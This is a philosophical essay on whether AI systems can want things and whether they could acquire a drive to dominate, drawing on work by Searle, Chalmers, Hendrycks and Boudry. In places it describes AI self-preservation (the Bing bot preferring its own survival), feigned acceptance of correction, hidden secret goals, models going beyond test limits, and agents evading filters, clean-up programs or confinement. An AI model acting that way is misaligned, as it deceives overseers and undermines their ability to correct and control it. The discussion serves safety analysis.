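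Schroeder drew on the computer science of reinforcement learning, so his theory looks well suited to AI. But developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it, so it may then complete a task a thousand times without becoming more likely to do it the same way again. If a desire has to be part of a working system of reward learning, the model could have desires on its last day of training and none on the day of its release, although its weights and behaviour are the same.

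The theory doesn't fit training perfectly either. Ann's own representation of the kingfisher sets off her reward signal, but a language model's score usually comes from outside, and the model needn't represent the score or what earned it. A defender of the theory might have to attribute the desire to the whole training system rather than the model.

A reward theorist could reply that learning doesn't have to be active all the time. If a drug blocked this kind of learning in Ann for an afternoon, she would surely still want to see a kingfisher. But the drug would only stop Ann from using her capacity to learn. It is less clear that a released model has that capacity, because the scoring program and the procedure that adjusts the weights were never parts of the model.

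Another reply is that released models still learn, though their weights don't change. If a user gives a model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks about Marie Curie, the model learns from the examples to answer with a nationality. Goldstein and Levinstein use this "in-context learning" to answer a different objection, that a system has no beliefs if it can't change them. They distinguish the representations stored in the weights, which stay fixed after training, from the active ones, which respond to evidence during a conversation.

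This works better for beliefs than for desires. The research they cite compares in-context learning to Bayesian inference, a way of revising beliefs based on evidence. For desires, Schroeder's theory would also require an internal signal that responds to success and strengthens whatever led to it. An agent that sees a test fail and tries another method might have such a signal, or it might just have learned that the first method doesn't work.

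A reward theorist can also accept that most released models have no desires. This would imply very little about their behaviour, since training has already shaped it and a model that has stopped learning can still carry out a plan. Suppose a company released two copies of the same model and let only one keep learning from reward. For the first hour they might do exactly the same things, including dangerous ones, even though only one would have wants in Schroeder's sense.

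### Reading a system's attitudes from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers defines propositional interpretability as explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, ideally by examining their internal mechanisms. Much existing research looks for concepts, but knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to know how the model combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the model's attitude toward what it represents. A model that represents a war as having broken out might believe that one has, or might have war as a goal.

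The project resembles a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. How could we work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean? Nobody could know that much about a real person, but developers come close with an AI system, because they can inspect its weights and activations and test how it behaves under different conditions.

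Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. The log of a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the research to take decades. Researchers could keep such a log without deciding whether the system has a mind, because Chalmers is willing to use "goal" in a broad sense that applies even to a thermostat.

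To decide what a state represents, philosophers usually look at what information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Current methods do this fairly well for some beliefs. For example, researchers adjusted one of a model's middle layers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edit was fragile. The same model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked which tower Rome has.

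Goals are harder to find with a probe, because researchers need correctly labeled examples to train one. For the Othello model they could get the labels from the board, but for goals they would already have to know some of the model's goals.

A sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once, can find things nobody thought to look for. Using one with 34 million features, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and when they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had sycophancy as a goal, or even that it was using the concept. People can flatter their boss without thinking of it as flattery. Similarly, a feature that is active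 whenever a model collects passwords wouldn't by itself show that the model has the goal of collecting them.

Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before answering, and this reasoning sometimes mentions goals. But Chalmers notes that it often gives false reasons for the answer and is likely to leave out important attitudes. More recently, Karvonen and colleagues have developed "activation oracles", which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. These have helped uncover misalignment that came from further training. This is encouraging, although a tendency that researchers can produce on purpose may be easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

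### Can internals identify a desire without behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of desire to become easier for representationalists, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. But Friedman and Duede suspect that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for telling whether a model has desires, and that we will need to see how it behaves in many settings.

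They worry that a probe may have found something other than what its label suggests. A probe for statements the model takes to be true might instead be detecting statements that experts widely believe, because the same examples would fit both. They also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and plan accordingly, without believing it. We can tell because she stops relying on it when she leaves the courtroom. To draw the same distinction in a model, we would have to change the situation or the stakes and see whether it kept treating the statement as true.

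Friedman and Duede discuss a view on which a system has a desire if it has enough of a cluster of features, including acting to get something, taking pleasure in it, believing it good and paying attention to information about it. They think studying a model's internals could help us look for these features, but they would also like to see how the model behaves when, for instance, some of its options affect its survival.

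They support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish alter their electric fields when they meet, to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals are mainly for communication, while prey produces narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

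The objection is convincing against anyone who hopes to recognise a desire from a snapshot of activity. Chalmers could accept much of it, since looking at how a system uses a state already involves looking at what the state makes it do. Friedman and Duede think interpretability can't provide the whole explanation, or even most of it, but they don't think researchers should give up on it.

Examining a model's internals may still help where behaviour is no guide. For example, the agent that has always accepted correction may only be waiting until it can refuse. Suppose researchers find an internal pattern that appears whenever the agent pretends to agree with someone, in harmless cases where they can check. If the same pattern appears each time the agent accepts correction, they have some evidence that it is waiting. They needed behaviour to work out what the pattern meant, but they can then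 use the pattern where a behavioural test would be too dangerous.

This assumes that the pattern means the same thing in both cases. Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Its makers had trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed on statements that contained "not".

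## Does wanting require life, consciousness or a self?

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and could log every goal in a system's activations, some philosophers would still say that the system wants nothing, just as the paper a novel is printed on has none of the characters' ambitions. They disagree about what is missing. Searle thinks the machine's purposes are really ours, others think the machine has nothing to lose, and others think it would have to feel something before it could want anything.

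### Borrowed purposes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares a thirsty person with a "thirsty" lawn and with the French sentence *j'ai grand soif*. The person wants to drink, whatever anyone else thinks. The lawn only behaves a little as if it wanted water. The sentence is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, which Searle calls derived intentionality. He thinks a computer can resemble the lawn or the sentence but can't want things as the person does.

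Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, concerns a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass out sensible answers that he doesn't understand. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and the argument seems to work for wanting too. If one of his answers asks for a bowl of soup, we learn nothing about whether the man is hungry. Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

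Searle later denied that a machine even runs a program by itself. Preston criticises this argument but thinks it contains an important point. He explains that it starts from the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. Nothing in a circuit is a 0 or a 1 by nature, so somebody has to assign the digits. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4. On Searle's view, that output means nothing until a person interprets it. If a machine's arithmetic depends on people's interpretation, its goals presumably do too.

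But people can't interpret a machine however they like. Millhouse's test rules out most interpretations, such as reading a thermostat's clicks as a game of chess. And if an agent deletes a file, the file is gone whether or not anyone interprets what happened.

Dennett argues that a purpose can be real even if it is borrowed from someone else. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he asks you to imagine having yourself frozen inside a robot so that you can see the 25th century. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for 400 years. You can't give it orders while you are asleep, so it has to make its own plans, and you might hate some of them. All its purposes come from yours. But natural selection built people in much the same way, as vehicles for their genes, so if the robot's purposes aren't real because they are borrowed, ours aren't real either.

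Searle could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have got ours from it. That is true, but a want doesn't seem less real because it came from a mind. If parents have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and she grows up wanting to farm because they raised her to, the want is still hers. So Searle's argument has to rest on something the machine lacks now, which for him is consciousness.

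Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the way language models work prevents them from having the kind of intention that settles what a word means. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. A model works with fragments of text that each have an identification number, and "bat" has the same number in both senses. Its training corrects it only about which fragment comes next. If it intends anything at all, they say, it intends to predict the missing fragment.

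The point about "bat" holds only for the network's input. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each fragment starts as a fixed list of numbers, which the network's layers then adjust based on the words before that fragment. After a few layers, the list for a bat in a cave can be quite different from the list for a bat in a cricket match.

Hattangadi and Schoubye also accept that intentions can be implicit, and that an implicit intention amounts to a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. The Othello experiments found roughly this kind of connection in a model trained only on lists of moves. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that a list of moves completely determines an Othello board, but no amount of text does that for their example, the New York subway.

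### Something to lose

Enactivists think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. They believe a thermostat can't want anything because its own existence doesn't depend on what it does. If it fails, the room freezes but the thermostat remains intact.

Their approach builds on the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as systems that keep producing the parts that produce them. A cell makes the membrane that holds in the chemicals it needs to make more membrane. If this process stops, the cell falls apart, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad for it. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson discusses bacteria that swim towards sugar, which is food only because there are organisms that need it.

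Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). He pointed out that self-production by itself only separates the living from the dead. For things to matter to a creature, it must also be able to tell that it is getting into trouble while it can still do something about it.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger applies similar ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from somebody else. Most problems that organisms face are also badly defined, and an algorithm works only on problems that someone has already defined. He concludes that artificial "agents" aren't proper agents and that current methods are very unlikely to produce a general intelligence.

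A company can switch off a model for a year and restart it unchanged, whereas an animal must keep its body running or die. But people want many things that don't help them survive, and a hunger striker risks death for what he wants. Enactivists can answer that only a creature with needs could come to care about anything, even if it later cares more about something other than those needs. Some of them, including Di Paolo, add that habits can sustain themselves much as organisms do. This helps explain the hunger striker, but it weakens the link between wanting and being alive, because a pattern of activity in software might sustain itself too.

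A developer could also try to give a machine something to lose, for example by giving an agent a bank account and deleting the agent if it can't pay for its own computing. An enactivist would probably say that the threat is only the developer's rule, and that other people built and maintain the servers, so the agent still isn't producing itself. That objection is fair, but it makes the enactive theory look more like a description of the things that have wanted anything so far than an account of what wanting is.

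Goldstein and Levinstein answer the related objection that language models lack bodies to act with. They point to Google's PaLM-E, which connected a language model to a robotic arm that could fetch a bag of potato chips from a counter. They also see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack desires. But that person would still be alive, so the example doesn't answer Thompson and Di Paolo.

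Enactivists are right that an organism has a stake in its own survival before it makes any plans. This matters for domination because a machine may have no such stake unless its training gives it one. Even without one, it may still have to keep running to finish a task.

### Wanting and feeling

If Ann felt nothing when she saw her kingfisher, and would have felt nothing if she had missed it, we might doubt that she had wanted to see it. Some philosophers think that desires are, at least in part, tendencies to feel glad or disappointed at how things turn out. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sun and have such feelings about the weather, but cannot do anything. If they have desires, wanting doesn't require a disposition to act, and feeling may be what matters.

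Searle's broader requirement is that a mental state must be conscious or be the kind of state that could become conscious. A sleeping woman still wants to pass her driving test, because she can wake up and think about it. On his view, nothing in a computer could become conscious in this way, so a computer has goals only in the figurative sense that a dry lawn is thirsty.

Evidence suggests that wanting and enjoying are less closely connected than they seem. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in motivation. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved unless fed, but they still made the faces rats make when they taste something sweet. Conversely, addicts can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines an extreme version of *Star Trek*'s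 Vulcans that is conscious but feels no pleasure, pain or emotion. Such a Vulcan could apparently still want to understand the universe.

These cases are a problem for the view that desire is just a tendency to enjoy things. But addicts and Vulcans are conscious, and most people assume rats are too, so the cases don't show that something with no experience could want anything.

If wanting does require feeling, we need to know whether language models feel, and what they say about it is poor evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Claude models express distress when people keep asking for harmful material, and joy when they fix a difficult bug. The researchers don't know of anything in Claude's later training that would directly encourage this. They think the network has learned to model people and predicts that a person in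 that position would express emotion. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person and claimed to be wearing a blazer and red tie. Since Claude can make false claims about its clothes, its reports of joy and distress may also be false.

A model's expressions of emotion can help an observer predict how it will behave, whether or not the model feels anything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

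### Playing a part

Perhaps the distress belongs to a character that the network is only playing. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They think we can still use ordinary words like "want" about a chatbot as long as we remember that it is playing a part.

A language model doesn't play a part as a human actor would. In a game of twenty questions, an honest person thinks of an object and sticks to it. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a model needn't have chosen any object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. They suggest that the model keeps many possible characters open at once, and that each new line of the conversation rules some out. We assumed that the agent that has always accepted correction either wants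 correction or is biding its time, but its character may be open in the same way, with no fact yet about which one it is playing. However, further training may have settled this before the conversation began.

Shanahan doesn't think the difference between playing a character with desires and having desires is fixed. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that talk of an agent's beliefs becomes more literal as the agent gains ways to check what it says against the world. A longer life and a lasting memory might do the same for talk of needs, desires and a self. His *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that once we have described how people use such words in practical life, there is nothing left to say. On this view, someone who knows exactly how an agent behaves and how we talk about it shouldn't expect to discover anything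 more about whether it *really* wants things. Searle would presumably reply that whether a man is thirsty doesn't depend on how anyone talks about him.

Mallory's fictionalism gives the user a larger role. Mallory thinks a chatbot's output is a prop in a game of make-believe, like the one children play when they agree that the floor is lava. They don't believe it, but they still have to jump from chair to chair. Although a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, it makes it appropriate to imagine that a character has said something. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, even though she had watched him work on it for months. He thought the program was producing delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she need not have been deluded, because she could imagine that the program was intelligent without believing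 it. We can also learn real facts from make-believe. For instance, we learn where the town of Crotone is when we're told that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot.

Mallory's account works well for ELIZA but less well for a bot that can take actions. An actor playing a spendthrift loses real money if the cheques he writes on stage come from his own chequebook. Likewise, if an agent plays a character who wants to pay an invoice, and its software has access to a bank account, real money leaves the account. Mallory's account covers only chatbots that existed in 2023, and Mallory allows that later systems might have intentions of their own.

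Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds discuss a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that told a user it would probably choose its own survival over his. They regard this as role play, but warn that a bot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat.

### Behind the character

Marks and colleagues asked a base model to continue a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. The model wrote that David had secretly been pursuing the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about David's goals, even if it is risky to talk about the model's. On their account, later training refines one such character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

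They also show how a character can acquire a want that nobody trained into it. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let it finish the sentence. Claude wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it very implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal. They think the network gave the Assistant the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have.

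Views differ on whether the network has any aims of its own. In one view, the network plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. People often illustrate this with a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. In another view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The network then has no plans for the Assistant and only computes what the Assistant would probably do. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

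The difference matters for safety tests. If the operating-system picture is right, a developer who makes the Assistant honest has dealt with most of the problem, although a user may still persuade the network to play another character. If there is a shoggoth, the Assistant's honesty is little evidence of the network's aims. One way to look for a shoggoth would be to have the network play many characters and see whether the same goal keeps appearing in those who have no reason to share it.

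### One wanter or millions

Even if the wants belong to a character, it is unclear how many characters there are. One model may be helping a man beat his sister at chess and, at the same time, helping her beat him. If the wants belonged to the model itself, it would want each of them to beat the other.

Congdon describes four candidates that Chalmers considers for the thing we talk to: the model, a copy running on particular hardware, a virtual copy, and a thread, which follows one conversation. The copy on particular hardware is a poor candidate, because different servers can handle successive messages in the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual copy to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines all over the world may store and update the cart, but the shopper deals with one persisting cart, and nobody calls it unreal. Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual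 entities tied to the memory of a single conversation. Congdon complains that this concentrates on the mechanics and avoids the more interesting problem of experience.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that companies' use of several models to simulate one character is a reason to deny that the character exists as a mind. According to *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he argues that because several models may take part in a single conversation, there is no continuous mind that could be the character, and the user only imagines one.

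Keeling and Street defend the possibility that characters have minds, which would be real patterns in the conversation rather than in the model. They have a good case by Dennett's standard. If a few beliefs and desires summarise what the character does throughout the conversation, it shouldn't matter which computers produced its messages. Birch could accept the pattern and still deny that it is a mind, much as Block did with his lookup table.

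Goldstein offers another reply to those who say that the model is only playing roles. He and Levinstein suggest that each session produces its own agent. If so, the chess player in one conversation and the poet in another could each have their own desires, and the lack of a shared set wouldn't show, as the critics claim, that neither has any real ones. This reply doesn't address a character who changes his mind every few lines within the same session, and it is compatible with Mallory's view that all these characters are fictional.

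### Danger, harm and blame

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much cleverer than people might destroy us. Searle wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that worrying about a maliciously motivated machine makes sense only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. He therefore saw no real danger of computers rising up and killing us by themselves.

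The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom never relied on malice. In a footnote, Bostrom said that whether a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle had also denied that the chess computer Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat Garry Kasparov. MIRI answers by asking readers to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue's knight can crush them. They would care which positions the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and could decide later what counts as a chess player. Much simpler software has already done damage without wanting anything in Searle's sense. In 2012, defective trading code lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

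This reply seems right, and it applies to a drive to dominate as well as to control sought as a means to other goals, since an agent that only quasi-desired to give orders for their own sake would still give them.

A theory of wanting can reassure us about danger only if it also predicts something about behaviour. Jaeger's does, because he expects algorithms to do badly at problems that nobody has defined for them. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against him, since OpenAI's models found a way to pursue their test by going outside its limits. Jaeger could reply that people still set the test, but that would not have made the breach any less of a problem for Hugging Face.

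A quasi-desire may be enough to make an agent dangerous without being enough to give it moral standing. MIRI notes that learning whether bears are conscious might not change how we protect ourselves from them, though it would change how we ought to treat them. Goldstein and Levinstein say that one important account of what can be harmed is based on the satisfaction of desires, but they allow that consciousness may also be necessary. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a system's competence doesn't automatically imply that it has experiences or a welfare.

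It also matters morally which thing has the wants. If each conversation has its own wants, someone who opens 40 chats creates 40 beings with desires, and may leave most of those desires unfulfilled by closing the chats. If the wants belong to the trained network, closing a chat matters much less, and the serious question is what happens when the developer changes the weights.

Responsibility probably requires more than a goal and a plan. We usually blame people only if they could understand why what they did was wrong and act on that understanding, and we expect blame to make some difference to them. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits still depend on how people design and use it. The term implies nothing about moral responsibility. If such a tool empties a customer's account, its quasi-desires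 may explain what it did. But the conversation in which it happened may be over by the time the customer complains, while the company that gave the tool access to the account can still answer for it.

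## Would an AI have a drive to dominate if it did not evolve?

Even if a machine can want things, it may not want rank or control over others. Several well-known researchers are confident that it won't. They think people want rank and control because of how our ancestors evolved, and that machines did not evolve that way.

### Horns, elephants and ambition

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compare intelligence to horns. Both can help an animal win a contest for rank without making it want to enter one. They think we associate intelligence with dominance because we are primates, and our ancestors used their intelligence to gain status over each other.

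The psychologist Steven Pinker holds much the same view. He accepts that machines could think, and he opens *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) by praising Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation. But he believes stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, as Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that intelligence and the will to power are separate traits that happen to occur together in humans.

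The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals that seek dominance do so because natural selection built the drive into them.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. Nothing else about the way people make AI systems gives them the drive.

If all four are true, an AI system won't want dominance for its own sake, however intelligent it becomes. Zador, LeCun and Pinker say little to defend the last premise, though their argument depends on it. A system that did not evolve could still acquire a drive to dominate in some other way, just as a man who has never been to France could have learned French somewhere else. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which assumes that developers succeed in setting the goals they intend. Language models could also pick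 up the drive from their training text, because it was written by people, who did evolve.

The claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals is partly a matter of definition, but there is some evidence for it too. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and that these programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill at a task doesn't create ambition by itself, though it is limited because chess programs can only choose moves.

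Zador and LeCun's own evidence comes from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although the males sometimes fight over them. The comparison between the sexes is most useful because males and females of a species are presumably about equally intelligent. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Two species can't establish a general law, but they do show that an animal can be intelligent without caring much about rank.

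They also claim that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest among us. They cite no study, and even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence about whether smarter people seek power more often than others do, which is what we need to know. If the smartest 1% of a country's population sought power exactly as often as everyone else, 99% of power-seekers would come from outside that group. If they sought it five times as often, about 95% still would. The claim also doesn't distinguish people like the tennis club chairman, who enjoys being in charge, from people like the mother who ran for the school board to save a bus.

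In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker attributes human despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, and denies that they are an inevitable feature of intelligent systems. This seems right, but most people who worry about AI would still worry if the chance of it having a drive to dominate were only 5%.

### Hendrycks on competition among machines

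Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already compete and vary, and that natural selection will act on them as it acts on animals.

Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection. Individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must tend to inherit what made their parents successful. These conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into the next generation.

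Hendrycks expects competition to push people to hand over more and more decisions to AIs and to choose the most effective agents available. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that does the same may lose a war. He predicts that the agents people choose will tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where animals return favours, and he doubts that either condition would protect us from machines that surpass us at everything.

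However, he uses the word "selfish" broadly. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his co-authors apply it to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A program that takes over the work of 1,000 clerks counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. It resembles Butler's machines, which came to dominate without wanting anything. Evidence that selection makes AI systems selfish in this broad sense isn't yet evidence that it gives them a drive to dominate.

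### Wolves and spaniels

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too easily met to support Hendrycks's conclusion.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate, and individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI development differs in both respects, because engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once, with some idea of what the change will do, and companies borrow freely from their rivals. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people decide which systems to keep.

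Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting, so they apply to dog breeding too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But most breeders want gentle, obedient animals, and a dog that attacks people is likely to leave no descendants because its owner has it put down. Over many generations, this selection produces gentle, obedient breeds such as spaniels.

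This creates a dilemma for Hendrycks. If "natural selection" includes breeding, it doesn't generally produce selfish creatures. If it means only blind selection, where nobody is choosing, it does tend to produce them, but he hasn't shown that AI systems undergo it. Boudry and Friederich think he shifts from the broad meaning to the narrow one. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree, but they think the distinction is decisive for what kind of creature results.

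By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when it regains that control. AI systems are domesticated in this sense. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 competing with other models and copying itself. Developers also try to get rid of systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object to defining domestic species by human control, because such species have arisen from a wider range of relationships. This is a fair objection, but Boudry and Friederich's argument would work just as well without the word "domestication", because it depends only on who decides which systems get copied.

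They caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeding can also leave old instincts in place. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry notes that cattle still struggle for their lives after thousands of years on farms. He would like AI developers to build something closer to the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten. Developers may have an easier job than farmers, since an AI system has no wild ancestor whose instincts they must remove.

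### Careless breeders and clever animals

Hendrycks could answer that companies racing to develop AI will breed AI systems carelessly. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also mention nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy despite early fears that competition would lower its safety standards.

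Passengers hear about plane crashes, though, while a customer may have no way to discover a bad tendency in a language model. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to understand than a reactor and can go wrong in many more ways. They note that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes, and that their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous. A poisonous potato isn't selfish, so the example supports their point that selection isn't blind just because breeders don't understand the mechanism. But it also shows that selection guided by people can still produce something harmful.

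A more serious problem is that an intelligent agent might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent must already have selfish aims before it can hide them, so deception doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but selection can act on even a little selfishness, whatever its source. Breeders who remove the selfish agents they detect will keep the ones that hide it best. Boudry and Friederich say this would be a Darwinian process only if each generation became slightly more selfish without the designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that.

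### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. This distinction is very close to the one between domesticated and feral AI.

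In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve there without anyone designing them, and so do parasites that live off other parasites. The programs are far simpler than a language model, so none of this requires intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives a biological example, the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate mammals.

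Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows to give twice as much milk didn't make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for intelligence, and an agent that is twice as good at programming is probably also better at getting round the software that confines it.

Boudry answers that becoming more able to escape doesn't make anything want to escape. This is a good defence of the claim about motives, but his opponents are worried about losing control, and an AI that is able to escape becomes a problem as soon as it has any reason to do so.

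They also disagree about how close we are to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry notes that the researchers chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving programming problems, and he seems right that this still makes them the breeders in this case.

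The answer is less clear for models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors think that thousands of users, hobbyists and criminals choosing among variants look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who often selected without realising it, and that their different tastes led to many breeds. A criminal who selects for agents that evade filters is still a breeder. This is true, but some traits appeal to breeders with different aims. A fraudster, a spammer and an impatient shopkeeper might all keep whichever agent is best at getting past restrictions.

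Boudry accepts their warning about failed attempts at control. Such attempts can select for agents that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are spreading across the internet, and 10 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up program deletes 95% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of the hiders. After one sweep, hiders make up about 14% of the survivors. If both kinds of survivor multiply at the same rate between sweeps, a second sweep raises the hiders' share to 72% and a third to nearly 98%.

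He doesn't think this would end in disaster. Computer viruses and the programs that remove them have been competing for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. That is plausible if the obedient systems stay obedient and are about as capable as the feral ones. But most computer viruses can't change themselves, so their record is weak evidence about opponents that can plan.

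In May 2026, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* presented Boudry's case to a general audience. *PNAS* then published his commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but said that Müller and his co-authors had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that when the collapse of society is a possible outcome, regulators should plan for the worst that experts consider possible.

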